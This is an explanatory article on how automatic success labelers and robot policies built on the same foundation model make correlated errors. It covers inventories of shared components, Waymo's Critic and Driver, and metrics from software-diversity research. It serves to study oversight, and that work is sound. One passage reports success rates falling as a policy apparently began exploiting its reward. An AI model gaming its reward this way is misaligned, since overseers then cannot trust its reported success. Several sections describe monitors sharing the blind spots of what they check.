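# Correlated errors when automatic labelers and robot policies share a foundation model

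## When one pretrained model both labels the data and underlies the policy

Robots increasingly learn to handle objects from recordings of their own attempts. Each recording needs a label for training, at minimum whether the attempt succeeded, and laboratories now often get that label from an AI model instead of a person. The labeling model and the model that controls the robot may be built on the same pretrained network or on close relatives. Two models make correlated errors when they fail on the same attempts more often than would happen by chance, given their separate error rates. These errors are hard to detect from the training process alone because the label and the robot's behavior agree.

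### From vision-language model to policy

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network pretrained on images and text, largely from the internet, that answers questions about pictures or video. A policy is the model that controls the robot. It takes in camera images, an instruction such as "put the grapes in the box", and the robot's state (joint positions, gripper opening). It outputs movements, usually a short sequence at a time.

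Engineers used to train a new policy for each robot and task, using datasets several orders of magnitude smaller than the data behind a VLM. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy made by training a VLM further, on robot recordings, until it outputs actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, which represented robot movements as text tokens so that the network could output them the same way it outputs words. Many later VLAs add a separate module that turns the network's internal features into smooth, continuous motion.

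A policy's backbone is the pretrained network it is built from, and turning that network into a policy can take few changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared VLMs as backbones in *VLM4VLA*. They added one learnable token after the image and the instruction, then passed the network's final representation of that token through a small extra network that outputs the movements. These additions made up less than 1% of the parameters. Policies that started from a VLM consistently beat policies trained from scratch, which explains the method's appeal, but a VLM's scores on general tests were a poor predictor of how well the resulting policy worked.

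Action training changes the backbone. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested one VLM, Qwen3-VL, on POPE, which measures whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. Its score fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot data alone, and mixing in ordinary visual questions at a one-to-one ratio did not prevent a steep decline. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so a score that far below chance suggests that the model no longer answers properly in words. The result does not show how much of the model's original way of reading an image survives, so whether a labeler and a policy that start from the same backbone make the same mistakes has to be measured.

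Some systems may soon use a pretrained model as the policy without converting it first. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports 2026 evaluations in which the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 issued low-level robot commands directly, with their weights unchanged. Other work has used Fable 5 as a candidate judge of robot attempts, so the same model could be both judge and policy.

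### Why a model supplies the labels

An episode is one attempt at a task, from first movement to last. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) notes that a single experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of episodes, and that reviewing each by hand is costly. The older alternative is a hand-written rule that computes success from sensor readings. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes such rules as complex, brittle and the product of long trial and error for each task. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), early large-scale data collection on real robots concentrated on grasping because a robot can automatically detect whether it is holding an object. Few household or factory tasks have a comparable automatic test.

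Here, a labeler is any model that automatically labels episodes with a verdict of success or failure, a progress score, or a description of what happened. Lee and colleagues chose a progress score from 1 to 5 after policies in simulation learned markedly faster from a learned progress score than from a learned verdict. People also found the five steps easier to annotate consistently than a continuous scale.

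### One turn of the loop

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a complete loop of this kind on a real robot arm with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. From an image of the table, a VLM determines which tasks on a fixed list are possible. The system picks one and photographs the scene, the policy attempts the task, and the system takes a second photograph from the same viewpoint. The VLM then receives the instruction and both photographs and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. That number is the reward for reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. The learning adjusts a small add-on network that corrects the movements of a frozen VLA.

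In one representative run, the robot completed 456 episodes in six hours. People stepped in 30 times to rearrange objects but supplied no reward labels. By human assessment, the average success rate over five runs rose from 55% to 71.9%. The labeler, GPT-5.6 Terra, had agreed with human annotators on all 100 pairs of photographs in a preliminary test, and its running estimate of success at the end of training, 70.4%, was close to the human figure. So the loop can work well without human reward labels. The labeler and the VLA came from different developers, though, and most of the tasks ended in states that are easy to see in a photograph.

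Fang and colleagues also used the verdicts to allocate practice. They kept the last 20 verdicts for each task and gave more practice to tasks with low recent success. One wrong "success" verdict therefore raises a task's estimated success rate by five percentage points and reduces the practice it gets.

Other loops put the label to other uses:

- Filtering keeps the successful episodes and trains the policy to imitate them. *CoachSI* (2026) has a VLM suggest the next step to a stalled policy, and then trains the policy on the episodes that succeeded.
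- Weighting keeps every episode and lets some count for more. *Large Reward Models* (2026) scores up to ten frames of each recording for progress and averages the three highest scores, so three flattering frames are enough to give an episode a large weight.
- Relabeling changes the instruction. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, had a VLM describe what a failed attempt did accomplish, such as putting the wrong object in the bowl, and trained the policy on that description as an additional task. On a physical arm, success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, against 22% for a standard reinforcement learning method.

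A label can also reach the policy through another model. In *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the outcome labels train a value function, a network that estimates at each moment how far the robot is from finishing. The method marks actions that turned out better than this estimate, and the policy trains on all the data with the mark as an extra input. People supplied the reward feedback, but the value function has the same architecture as the policy, with a smaller VLM backbone. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) goes further and improves the trained model using its own predictions of the steps left until success.

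### False accepts and false rejects

A labeler can make two kinds of error, both defined against ground truth, meaning the real outcome as established by a person or an instrument independent of the labeler and the policy. A false reject marks a successful episode as a failure, which wastes a good example or, where the label is a reward, discourages a correct movement. A false accept marks a failed episode as a success, which puts a failure among the examples to imitate. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) calls this a false success and explains that it is harder to find than an ordinary failure because a stalled joint or a violent jerk leaves an obvious trace in the recording, while a peg that looks seated but is not may leave almost none.

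*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) compares successful and failed attempts in which the robot moved in nearly the same way and only the state of the object differed. The arm's motion gives little help in telling such attempts apart, so the label depends almost entirely on how the labeler interprets the object's state.

### How a policy can be wrong about an outcome

Anyone who knows the ground truth can mark a labeler's answer right or wrong, but a policy only outputs actions, so an observer has to infer from its next movements what state of the scene it is acting on. After a missed grasp, a policy that reopens the gripper and reaches again has responded correctly to the failure. Carrying the empty gripper to the box and opening it there is an unnoticed failure, in which the policy releases, stops or moves on as if the object were held or placed.

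VLAs do behave in this way. Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FoRe*, show one that continues to the transport stage while the object remains on the table. They write the condition as

π(transport | v, x, ℓ) > π(retry | v, x, ℓ),

where v stands for the camera images, x for the robot's own state and ℓ for the instruction. In words, after a failed grasp the policy gives more probability to carrying than to trying again.

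Their proposed explanation does not require the policy to misread an image. In successful demonstrations, the arm's position closely tracks the stage of the task. After a missed grasp, the arm is in a position normally associated with transport, so the policy may rely on that position and ignore the image. A second cause is that the training data consists almost entirely of uninterrupted successes, with few examples of going back, so a policy could detect the miss without having learned how to respond. Peng and colleagues split the task between separate policies, trained one of them to retry, and used a force reading to switch between them. Success on physical tasks rose by 25.0 percentage points with one VLA and 21.7 with another. These gains come from all the changes combined, so they do not isolate either cause. Carrying on after a failure is therefore evidence that the policy acted wrongly,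 but only weak evidence that it shares a visual blind spot with its labeler.

### A grasp that looks good from one camera

In the example used throughout, a gripper closes just beside an object, but from the main camera the jaws line up with the object and seem to have closed on it. The policy lifts and moves on, which is an unnoticed failure. The labeler then marks the recorded grasp as a success, which is a false accept. The episode is a shared error because the labeler and policy get it wrong in the same direction, both treating a bad grasp as good.

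The labeler's error in this example closely follows a recorded case. Navasardyan and colleagues show a robot arm that was supposed to put food in a box but never closed its jaws. The grapes look held in the first camera view, but the second and third views show them still on the table. The VLM received all three views and answered "success". They also found a general tendency to give that answer when the evidence was ambiguous. The policy's behavior in the example is the behavior Peng and colleagues describe. The example combines the two in one episode, but evidence that each occurs does not show how often they occur together in practice.

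Labeling errors can do more harm when they are concentrated on one kind of case than when they fall at random, even if the labeler's overall accuracy is the same. Suppose that a robot records 1,000 episodes, that 100 of them are grasps like the one above, and that the labeler is 90% accurate, so it gets 100 of the 1,000 wrong. If its errors fall at random, about 10 of the 100 bad grasps are labeled "success", and the policy still learns from the other 90 that closing beside the object fails. If its errors all fall on the bad grasps, all 100 enter training as successes.

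For this reason, an overall error rate can be misleading. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) found that a robot system tolerated moderate error in the success detector that tells it when to go on to its next subtask, but suffered significantly when the error was high. Tolerance of a given error rate is little evidence that a system would tolerate the same rate from a labeler whose errors all fall on one kind of grasp.

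Agreement between a policy and its labels is evidence that the policy is right only to the extent that the two could have disagreed. Suppose a policy acts as though it had succeeded in 100 episodes, of which 80 are real successes and 20 are unnoticed failures. A labeler that accepts 95% of the successes and 10% of the failures passes 78 episodes, and 76 of them (97%) are real successes. If the labeler shares the policy's blind spot and accepts 90% of the failures, it passes 94 episodes, and the same 76 successes make up only 81% of them. That is barely better than the 80% success rate before labeling, even though the labeler and policy now agree on 94 episodes instead of 78.

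## Tracing what the labeler and the policy share

A team starts by writing an inventory of every network, dataset, teacher model and camera that contributed to both the labeler and the policy. The team does this before measuring how often the two models fail together because the inventory requires only documents, configuration files and training logs, while the measurement requires robot episodes with known outcomes.

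An inventory of what the labeler and the policy share has to cover more than weights. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 models that score robot behavior and traces their errors to three origins. A frozen pretrained network keeps the biases of its pretraining. Fine-tuning adds whatever shortcuts the training labels allow. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, passes on the teacher's errors. A common origin makes it plausible that the labeler and the policy share an error, but does not prove that they do.

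### Degrees of sharing

The labeler and the policy are most closely linked when a single network serves as both. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a common version of this in reinforcement learning for VLAs. Developers freeze the vision-language backbone and train two additions on top of it, an action expert that outputs movements and a value head that estimates how well the attempt is going. If the backbone's features do not encode the gap between a gripper and the object beside it, neither addition can recover it from those features. A value head usually learns from rewards that come from elsewhere, so the inventory should also record their source.

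The labeler and the policy can also be copies of one checkpoint, a saved state of a network's weights. One copy can stay frozen as the labeler while the other continues to learn as the policy. Separate fine-tunes also start from the same weights but are trained for different jobs, often in different laboratories. Lee and colleagues made their labeler, RoboReward 8B, from the public model Qwen3-VL-8B. They froze the vision part of the network, so the labeler still processes images exactly as the public model does. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) lists the same model among the VLMs that Zhang and colleagues turned into policies.

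Some labelers and policies share only a vision encoder, the component that converts an image into numerical features. *OVOGO* (2026) built its critic, a network that scores a policy's actions, from a frozen SigLIP2 vision encoder and a frozen Gemma 3 language model, and trained only about 7.8 million parameters on top. A policy with the same encoder starts from the same visual features, whatever language model it uses.

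Models of different sizes in one family normally have separate weights but similar data and training methods. Liang and colleagues tested several such sets of models on videos of real robots and scored from 0 to 1 how well each model told progress from setbacks. Moving to the larger model changed the score by between −0.007 and +0.027. This gives little reason to expect a larger model to catch what a smaller one in its family misses, although two models can reach the same score with different errors.

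Models from different developers may still have learned from the same data. Developers train both policies and labelers on large public collections of robot recordings, such as Open X-Embodiment, DROID and BridgeData. These collections consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so two models trained on them may both have seen few failures.

A shared source of errors is harder to spot when the labeler and the policy were trained on data from the same third model. To create failures for RoboReward's training set, Lee and colleagues had a VLM describe successful recordings, had language models write instructions that the same recordings would not satisfy, and had a VLM check the results. Together with shortened recordings, this produced 54,135 examples. If another team used the same VLM to write instructions for its policy, the labeler and the policy would both have learned from that VLM's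 misreadings.

Finally, unrelated models can receive images from the same cameras. This can do as much harm as any closer link, because no model can detect an event that no camera captured. In the benchmark of Liang and colleagues, more than a third of single-camera views gave partial or insufficient evidence for judging the task, and none of the labelers they tested had a way to report that the view was inadequate.

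| What the two share | Where to look | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| One model in both roles | Training code; list of frozen and trainable parts | Whether training the scoring head also changes the backbone |
| Copies of one checkpoint | Run logs; file hashes | The training step of each copy and the rule for choosing it |
| Separate fine-tunes of the same weights | Model card; configuration file | The base model of a proprietary system |
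| Vision encoder only | Configuration file; comparison of weights | Whether later training changed the encoder |
| Different sizes in one family | The developer's technical report | Whether the small model learned from the large one |
| Pretraining data | Dataset lists for both models | Web data, and copies of one recording under several names |
| A common teacher | Prompts and code for captioning, filtering and generating data | The teacher's name and version |
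| The same cameras | Robot setup; the code that prepares the labeler's input | Cropping, resolution and dropped views |

If the labeler is proprietary, several of these entries can't be filled in. They should be marked "unknown" and counted as possible sharing, because a developer's silence about its training data is not evidence that the data differ.

### One training run for the reward and the policy

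*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, a Google DeepMind project, describes the clearest documented case of a labeler and a policy built from the same model, the 3-billion-parameter VLM PaLI. In the first stage, the researchers trained the whole network on recorded demonstrations. It learned to predict either the next action or steps-to-go, the number of time steps left until the goal, depending on the prompt. In the second stage, one checkpoint from this training became the policy and kept learning through practice, while another stayed frozen and did the labeling.

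Write d(o, g) for the frozen model's expected steps-to-go, given the observation o and the goal g. The reward for an action is the drop in that number:

r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g).

If the estimate falls from 20 steps to 17, the action earns 3. If the robot then drops the object and the estimate jumps from 17 to 25, that action earns −8. The same estimate also decides when the robot has succeeded:

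success(o, g) = 1 if d(o, g) ≤ s, and 0 otherwise,

where s is a very small number of steps. The researchers found this threshold significantly more reliable than training the network to classify success directly.

If the gripper closes just beside an object and the frozen model mistakes this for a good grasp, the model's steps-to-go estimate keeps falling as the arm moves, so the policy earns reward even though the gripper is empty. Once the estimate falls below the threshold, the episode ends as a success. The recording may stop before the robot does anything that would expose the mistake.

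The method nevertheless worked well on real robots. In LanguageTable, an arm pushes colored blocks around a board, following instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". Practice raised the success rate from about 62–63% to about 87–88%. The practice episodes added only about 3% to the number of episodes of this kind in the full demonstration set. Each experiment took about 20 hours. One person watched three or four robots and reset a station when a block fell off or the blocks needed shuffling, but supplied no success labels.

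The model's own threshold decided which practice episodes had succeeded, so the meaning of such a result depends on who judged the success rate. The researchers also saw success rates peak and then fall as practice continued, possibly because the policy had begun to exploit its reward.

### Two sizes of one model

Relying on a paper's abstract can put a labeler-policy pair in the wrong row of the inventory. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents VLAC as a single model, built on the VLM InternVL, that alternates between critic and actor. Depending on the prompt, it outputs a movement, judges whether the second of two images is closer to the goal than the first, or judges whether the task is done. According to the paper's implementation details, however, the robot experiments used a version with 2 billion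 parameters to act and a separate one with 8 billion to supply the rewards and determine when the task was done. Those runs therefore belong under "different sizes in one family".

The pair also has a training rule in common. VLAC learned to judge progress from more than 4,000 hours of human and robot video, using time as a stand-in for achievement. For a frame i in a recording of length T, a frame Δt later counts as an advance of

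Δt / (T − i).

Reaching the halfway point of the remaining recording counts as completing half the remaining task. Frames from the last 5% of a recording count as "done" and frames from the first 80% as "not done". This labeling is reasonable for the training recordings, which were all efficient successes, but those recordings provide no natural example of a robot that carries on smoothly after missing its grasp. The researchers partly compensated by reversing pairs of frames and mixing in instructions that did not match the video.

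VLAC raised success from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes across four real tasks. Each task's final rate comes from ten trials, so one trial shifts it by ten percentage points. The result shows that a labeler can effectively train a smaller model from its own family. But without a comparison against an equally good labeler from another family, we can't tell how many shared errors remained.

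### A common foundation model at Waymo

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, applies the same principle to a much larger system. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes three components adapted from one Waymo Foundation Model: a Driver that plans the car's movements, a Simulator that generates traffic, and a Critic that evaluates driving. For each component, engineers first adapt the foundation model into a large teacher model, then use it to train a smaller student that is efficient enough to run.

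The Critic searches driving logs for poor behavior. Waymo then generates better alternatives as training data, tests the retrained Driver in the Simulator and uses the Critic to verify the fix. If the shared model misrepresents a road situation, the Driver might handle it badly, the Critic might not flag it, and the Simulator might reproduce it incorrectly.

Waymo supplements this loop with other safeguards. The cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A separate onboard validation layer checks each planned path before the car follows it, and human experts take part in a safety review before deployment. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, calls the validation layer independent and says it checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws. The post also presents the Critic as a safeguard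 against a Driver "grading its own homework", although the Critic and the Driver derive from the same foundation model.

The validation layer is the more promising source of independent checks, but calling it "separate" does not fill in several entries in the inventory. The layer is AI-based, and neither post specifies where its weights and training data come from. The December post also says that the foundation model outputs detected objects and signals for validating paths. If the layer depends on those outputs, it would also miss a cyclist that the foundation model failed to detect.

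Waymo also trained the vision-language part of its foundation model using Gemini. An outside team that used Gemini to audit Waymo's driving logs might therefore be adding another model related to Waymo's own.

### The case for sharing

Builders have good reasons to accept these links, the simplest being that sharing a model saves resources. *ADAPT* (2026) describes a robot that navigates in the dark using sound and depth. Separate actor and critic networks would have duplicated its most resource-intensive component, so the two share one backbone, which the critic's training cannot alter. Sharing can also make maintenance easier. Waymo reports in its August post that a collection of specialized modules becomes unmaintainable at scale, while a few large models benefit more from additional data.

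Learning to judge may also make a policy better at acting. Zhai and colleagues compared versions of VLAC with and without pretraining on task progress. Average success over five tasks was 75% with this pretraining and 16% without it. The version without it sometimes moved on to placing an object that it had never grasped, which is the unnoticed failure in the running example. Some of the gain may come from seeing thousands of hours of additional video. Even so, a team that completely separated judging from acting might end up with a worse policy.

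A monitor connected to the policy can also have an advantage over an outside observer. According to Liang and colleagues, a policy's internal features can signal a failure before it becomes visible in the scene. However, developers have to refit such a monitor for each policy.

The strongest experimental support comes from *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*. The researchers compared three reward models in the simulated version of LanguageTable:

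- PaLI, with its full joint training on images and text.
- Uni-PaLI, which started from a vision model and a language model that had been pretrained separately, with no joint training.
- Scratch, which had PaLI's architecture but random initial weights.

All three then learned steps-to-go from robot demonstrations. PaLI produced the best policies, followed by Uni-PaLI and then Scratch. Scratch gave erratic results and little improvement when demonstrations were scarce. PaLI rewards with 20% of the demonstrations led to better policies than Uni-PaLI rewards with 80%.

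PaLI's pretraining also helped with an object absent from the robot data. The researchers replaced the blocks on the real table with a plastic banana, which tends to spin when pushed in the wrong place. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, the success rate rose from about 63% to about 85%. The policy had learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips.

These results show that a reward from a model closely related to the policy can train a robot with very little human labor, and that a weak reward model can waste most of the benefit of practice. A team that replaced a good related labeler with a poor unrelated one could easily end up with a worse robot.

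### Quality and relatedness changed together

The PaLI comparison does not show whether relatedness itself helps or harms, because the PaLI reward model was both the best pretrained of the three and the most closely related to the policies. The researchers had started every policy in the comparison from PaLI because policies started from Uni-PaLI and Scratch performed very poorly.

Uni-PaLI was not fully independent of PaLI either, because PaLI too began as separately pretrained vision and language models before its joint training. All three reward models also learned from the same kind of robot data. The experiment included no strong labeler from an unrelated model family.

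Other evidence suggests that quality matters regardless of ancestry. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy it trained. Their reward models were VLMs, while the policy was a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones and had learned from task demonstrations. They then tried a similar pairing on a real arm:

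| Source of reward | Success at moving a toy monkey | Success at opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Each rate comes from 20 trials. A labeler can evidently train a policy well without being built from the same model, and accuracy alone could explain the ranking of the PaLI reward models. To separate the effect of accuracy from that of a shared model, a team would need two labelers that are equally accurate on the same episodes, one related to the policy and one not. It would then train the same starting policy with each labeler and compare the success rates and the remaining errors.

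### When the cameras do not show the outcome

In the PaLI researchers' simulated insertion task, one robot arm picks up a socket, and the other picks up a peg and pushes it in. To succeed, the peg must reach the end of the socket, but *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* reports that none of the four cameras could show whether it had. Using a labeler from a different model family would not have solved this problem.

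The researchers therefore added a small bonus to the reward whenever the success condition was actually met, which the simulator could check because it tracks the exact position of every object. The policy then improved significantly. On a physical robot, this information would have to come from something other than those cameras, such as a contact sensor inside the socket or a person who checks the finished part.

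Sharing cameras is a smaller problem when the relevant fact is easy to see. In *CoachSI*, the VLM coach received the same camera images as the policy, yet it achieved 91% of the improvement produced by a coach with access to the simulator's exact state. The inventory should therefore record which cameras the two models use and whether those cameras show the condition that defines success.

### Pairings in 2026

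Recent projects range from distant pairs to ones that could easily turn out to be close relatives:

- *CoachSI* used Qwen3.8-27B as the coach for two policies, OpenWAM and Xiaomi-Robotics-1. The simulator determined success, so a misreading by the coach could give the robot a bad instruction but could not put a failed episode into the training data as a success.
- The labeler and the VLA in Fang and colleagues' loop came from different developers, but their pretraining data may still overlap.
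- *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies* (2026) built its critic on Cosmos-Reason2-2B. It tuned four of the upper language layers and froze the vision encoder and everything below them, following the method that the VLA GR00T N1.6 uses for its own backbone. A similar tuning method does not establish common weights, so a reviewer would still need the exact backbone of the policy that the critic steers.

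The Qwen family needs particular attention because it is popular for both labelers and policies. RoboReward is a Qwen-based labeler, and Liang and colleagues ran another, TOPReward, on Qwen3-VL-8B. Zhang and colleagues built policies from the 2B and 4B versions. Two teams in one company could each choose a sensible open model and end up with a labeler and a policy that started from identical weights.

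### A completed inventory

The entries below describe the simulated insertion task in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*. The labeler and the policy shared nearly everything, and the simulator's success condition was the main independent evidence.

| Item | Labeler | Policy | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role during practice | Frozen; predicts steps-to-go | Outputs actions; continues to learn | Separate copies |
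| Base model | PaLI, 3 billion parameters | PaLI, 3 billion parameters | Same |
| Checkpoint | Lowest validation error for steps-to-go; exact training step unknown | Taken after about 100,000–300,000 training steps | Same first training stage, probably different steps |
| Vision encoder | PaLI's, trained further on robot data | PaLI's, trained further on robot data, then frozen during practice | Same origin; weights may differ slightly |
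| Pretraining data | PaLI's images and text, with no robot data | PaLI's images and text, with no robot data | Same |
| Robot data | 5,000 or 10,000 simulated episodes, all successful | The same episodes | Same; no failed episodes |
| Teacher | A small diffusion policy trained on 800 human demonstrations | The same diffusion policy | Same |
| Cameras | Four views, each reduced to about 100 × 100 pixels | The same four views | Same; full insertion not visible |
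| Independent evidence | Simulator's success condition, added to the reward | Affects the policy only through the reward | Independent of both models |
| Joint errors | Unknown | Unknown | Needs measurement against the simulator's record |

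## Measuring how often labeler and policy are wrong together

To measure how often a labeler and a policy make the same mistake, which the inventory does not show, a team compares both with the known outcome of each episode. This requires a way to infer a verdict from the policy's behavior.

It is convenient to compare the labeler and the policy just after the gripper closes, when the object is either held or not. The labeler's text output and the policy's next action, continuing or retrying, can each be right or wrong about whether the object is held. Because there are only two possible answers, both give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. The comparison counts these shared errors but does not identify their cause.

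### The joint error rate

Let X equal 1 when the labeler is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let Y do the same for the policy. The labeler's error rate p is the average of X, and the policy's error rate q is the average of Y. The product XY equals 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the joint error rate. A variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 and has average p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). The error correlation r is therefore

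r = [P(both wrong) − pq] / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

and rearranging gives

P(both wrong) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

The term pq is the joint error rate expected if the two models' errors were independent, and the other term is the excess over that rate. If each model is wrong in 10% of cases, the square root equals 0.09, which gives the two situations below.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% |
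| Only the labeler wrong | 9% | 4.5% |
| Only the policy wrong | 9% | 4.5% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% |
| Labeler and policy agree | 82% | 91% |
| Share of labeler errors exposed by disagreement | 90% | 45% |

Neither model is more accurate in the right-hand column, but agreement is nine points higher and shared errors, which disagreement can't reveal, are more than five times as frequent. Better accuracy could produce almost the same agreement rate. If both error rates fell to 5% and the errors were independent, the two models would agree in 90.5% of cases and be wrong together in only 0.25%. The agreement rate alone is therefore not enough to tell improved accuracy from correlated errors.

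Applying the formula to failed episodes alone is often more useful. Then p is the share of failures that the labeler marks as successes, q is the share that the policy does not detect, and the joint rate is the share that would enter training as successes with no sign of the labeling error in the policy's behavior.

### Why errors coincide without shared weights

A positive r does not show that two models are related. Reliability engineers worked out why in the 1980s, when they asked whether programs written separately for the same job would fail independently.

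Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write to one specification. They defined a function θ(x), here called the difficulty of input x, as the proportion of these programs that fail on x. Two programs drawn independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

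P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the chance rate. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So when difficulty varies, programs that fail independently on any given input still fail together more often than chance over the whole set of inputs.

A labeler's and a policy's errors can be correlated even if they are independent on any particular grasp, because some grasps are harder for both models. Suppose that 90% of grasps are easy, with a 2% chance of error for each model, and that 10% are hard, with an 82% chance. Each model's overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10%. If their errors are independent on each grasp, the joint error rate is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or about 6.8%, which corresponds to r = 0.64. Knowing that the labeler was wrong raises the chance that the policy was also wrong from 10%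 to 68%, because the labeler's error suggests that the grasp was hard. On a robot, the hard cases might be transparent cups, or grasps in which the gripper hides the point of contact.

Hard cases also limit how much a vote can reduce errors. If three such models made independent errors, a majority vote would be wrong 2.8% of the time. In this example it is wrong about 9.3% of the time, and on the hard grasps its error rate is 91%, compared with 82% for a single model. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern for a hypothetical population of reliable programs, where a vote among five cut the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude instead of the more than five predicted under independence.

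Littlewood and Miller generalized this model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) by allowing the programs to come from different development methods, each with its own difficulty function. The excess is then the covariance of the two functions, which is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose that the labeler and the policy each have an 82% error rate on a tenth of the grasps, but on different tenths, and a 2% error rate elsewhere. Each is still wrong on 10% of grasps overall, but they are wrong together on only 0.36%, less than the 1% expected by chance. Such a labeler would be ideal for that policy, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application, and conclude that the degree of dependence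 has to be measured.

The best-known measurement comes from Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and all the others were right on more than 99% of the tests.

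Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times. Some pairs' failures were much more strongly correlated than this overall figure suggests. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of those and 613 others. If these two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. Other pairs never failed together.

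Some of the causes were ordinary oversights. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. In a questionnaire, the programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

Knight and Leveson limited their result to this one application, and they later defended the study in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The result is also less discouraging than its reputation suggests. According to Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three programs from the experiment, deciding by majority vote, were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups were less reliable than some single programs, so the average is little help to someone relying on a particular group.

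A robot team therefore needs a baseline for r. A correlation of 0.4 between a policy and a labeler from the same family is unremarkable if an unrelated labeler's correlation with the policy is also 0.4 on the same episodes. Pooling successes with failures can raise both correlations. If a labeler and the policy both make most of their mistakes on failed episodes, the outcome acts as a source of difficulty that correlates their errors, which is another reason to analyze failures separately.

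Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single coefficient could describe dependence that varies from input to input. For example, r might be 0.3 over all grasps but near zero for wooden blocks and very high for glassware, so r is worth calculating for each type of task and object that has enough errors.

### Which measures still work with two outcomes

Researchers who compare models use several measures of error overlap, and some that work well for multiple-choice questions are useless for success verdicts.

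*Agreement when both are wrong* is the share of joint errors in which the two models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses it on multiple-choice tests. On a question with four options, two models that each pick one of the three wrong answers at random would match a third of the time, so a higher rate suggests similar mistakes. When the only options are "success" and "failure", two wrong answers always match, so the measure is 100% for every pair of models.

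*Intersection over union* divides the number of cases both models get wrong by the number at least one gets wrong. It works with two outcomes and is easy to explain, but the score expected by chance depends on the error rates. Two independent models score about 5% if each has an error rate of 10%, and 25% if each has an error rate of 40%.

*Error consistency* corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare image classifiers with people. It applies a standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, to whether each answer is right or wrong:

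κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where the agreement expected by chance is (1 − p)(1 − q) + pq. In the example with r = 0.5, this gives (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Kappa and r are always equal when the two error rates are equal. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that kappa then has a concrete meaning. Imagine that one model copies the other's result, right or wrong, in a fraction of cases, and otherwise errs independently at the same rate. Kappa equals the fraction copied.

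A low kappa can be misleading when the error rates differ. If a labeler is wrong in 5% of cases and a policy is wrong in 20%, including every case where the labeler is wrong, disagreement between them will never expose a labeler error. Yet kappa is only 0.35 and r only 0.46, the highest values possible at these error rates.

*CAPA*, or chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, uses each model's confidence as well as its answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed it for language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions replaces the observed agreement in the formula for kappa. The chance term uses the average probability that each model gives to the correct answer, and spreads the remainder evenly over the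 wrong answers. If each model puts all its probability on one of two outcomes, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

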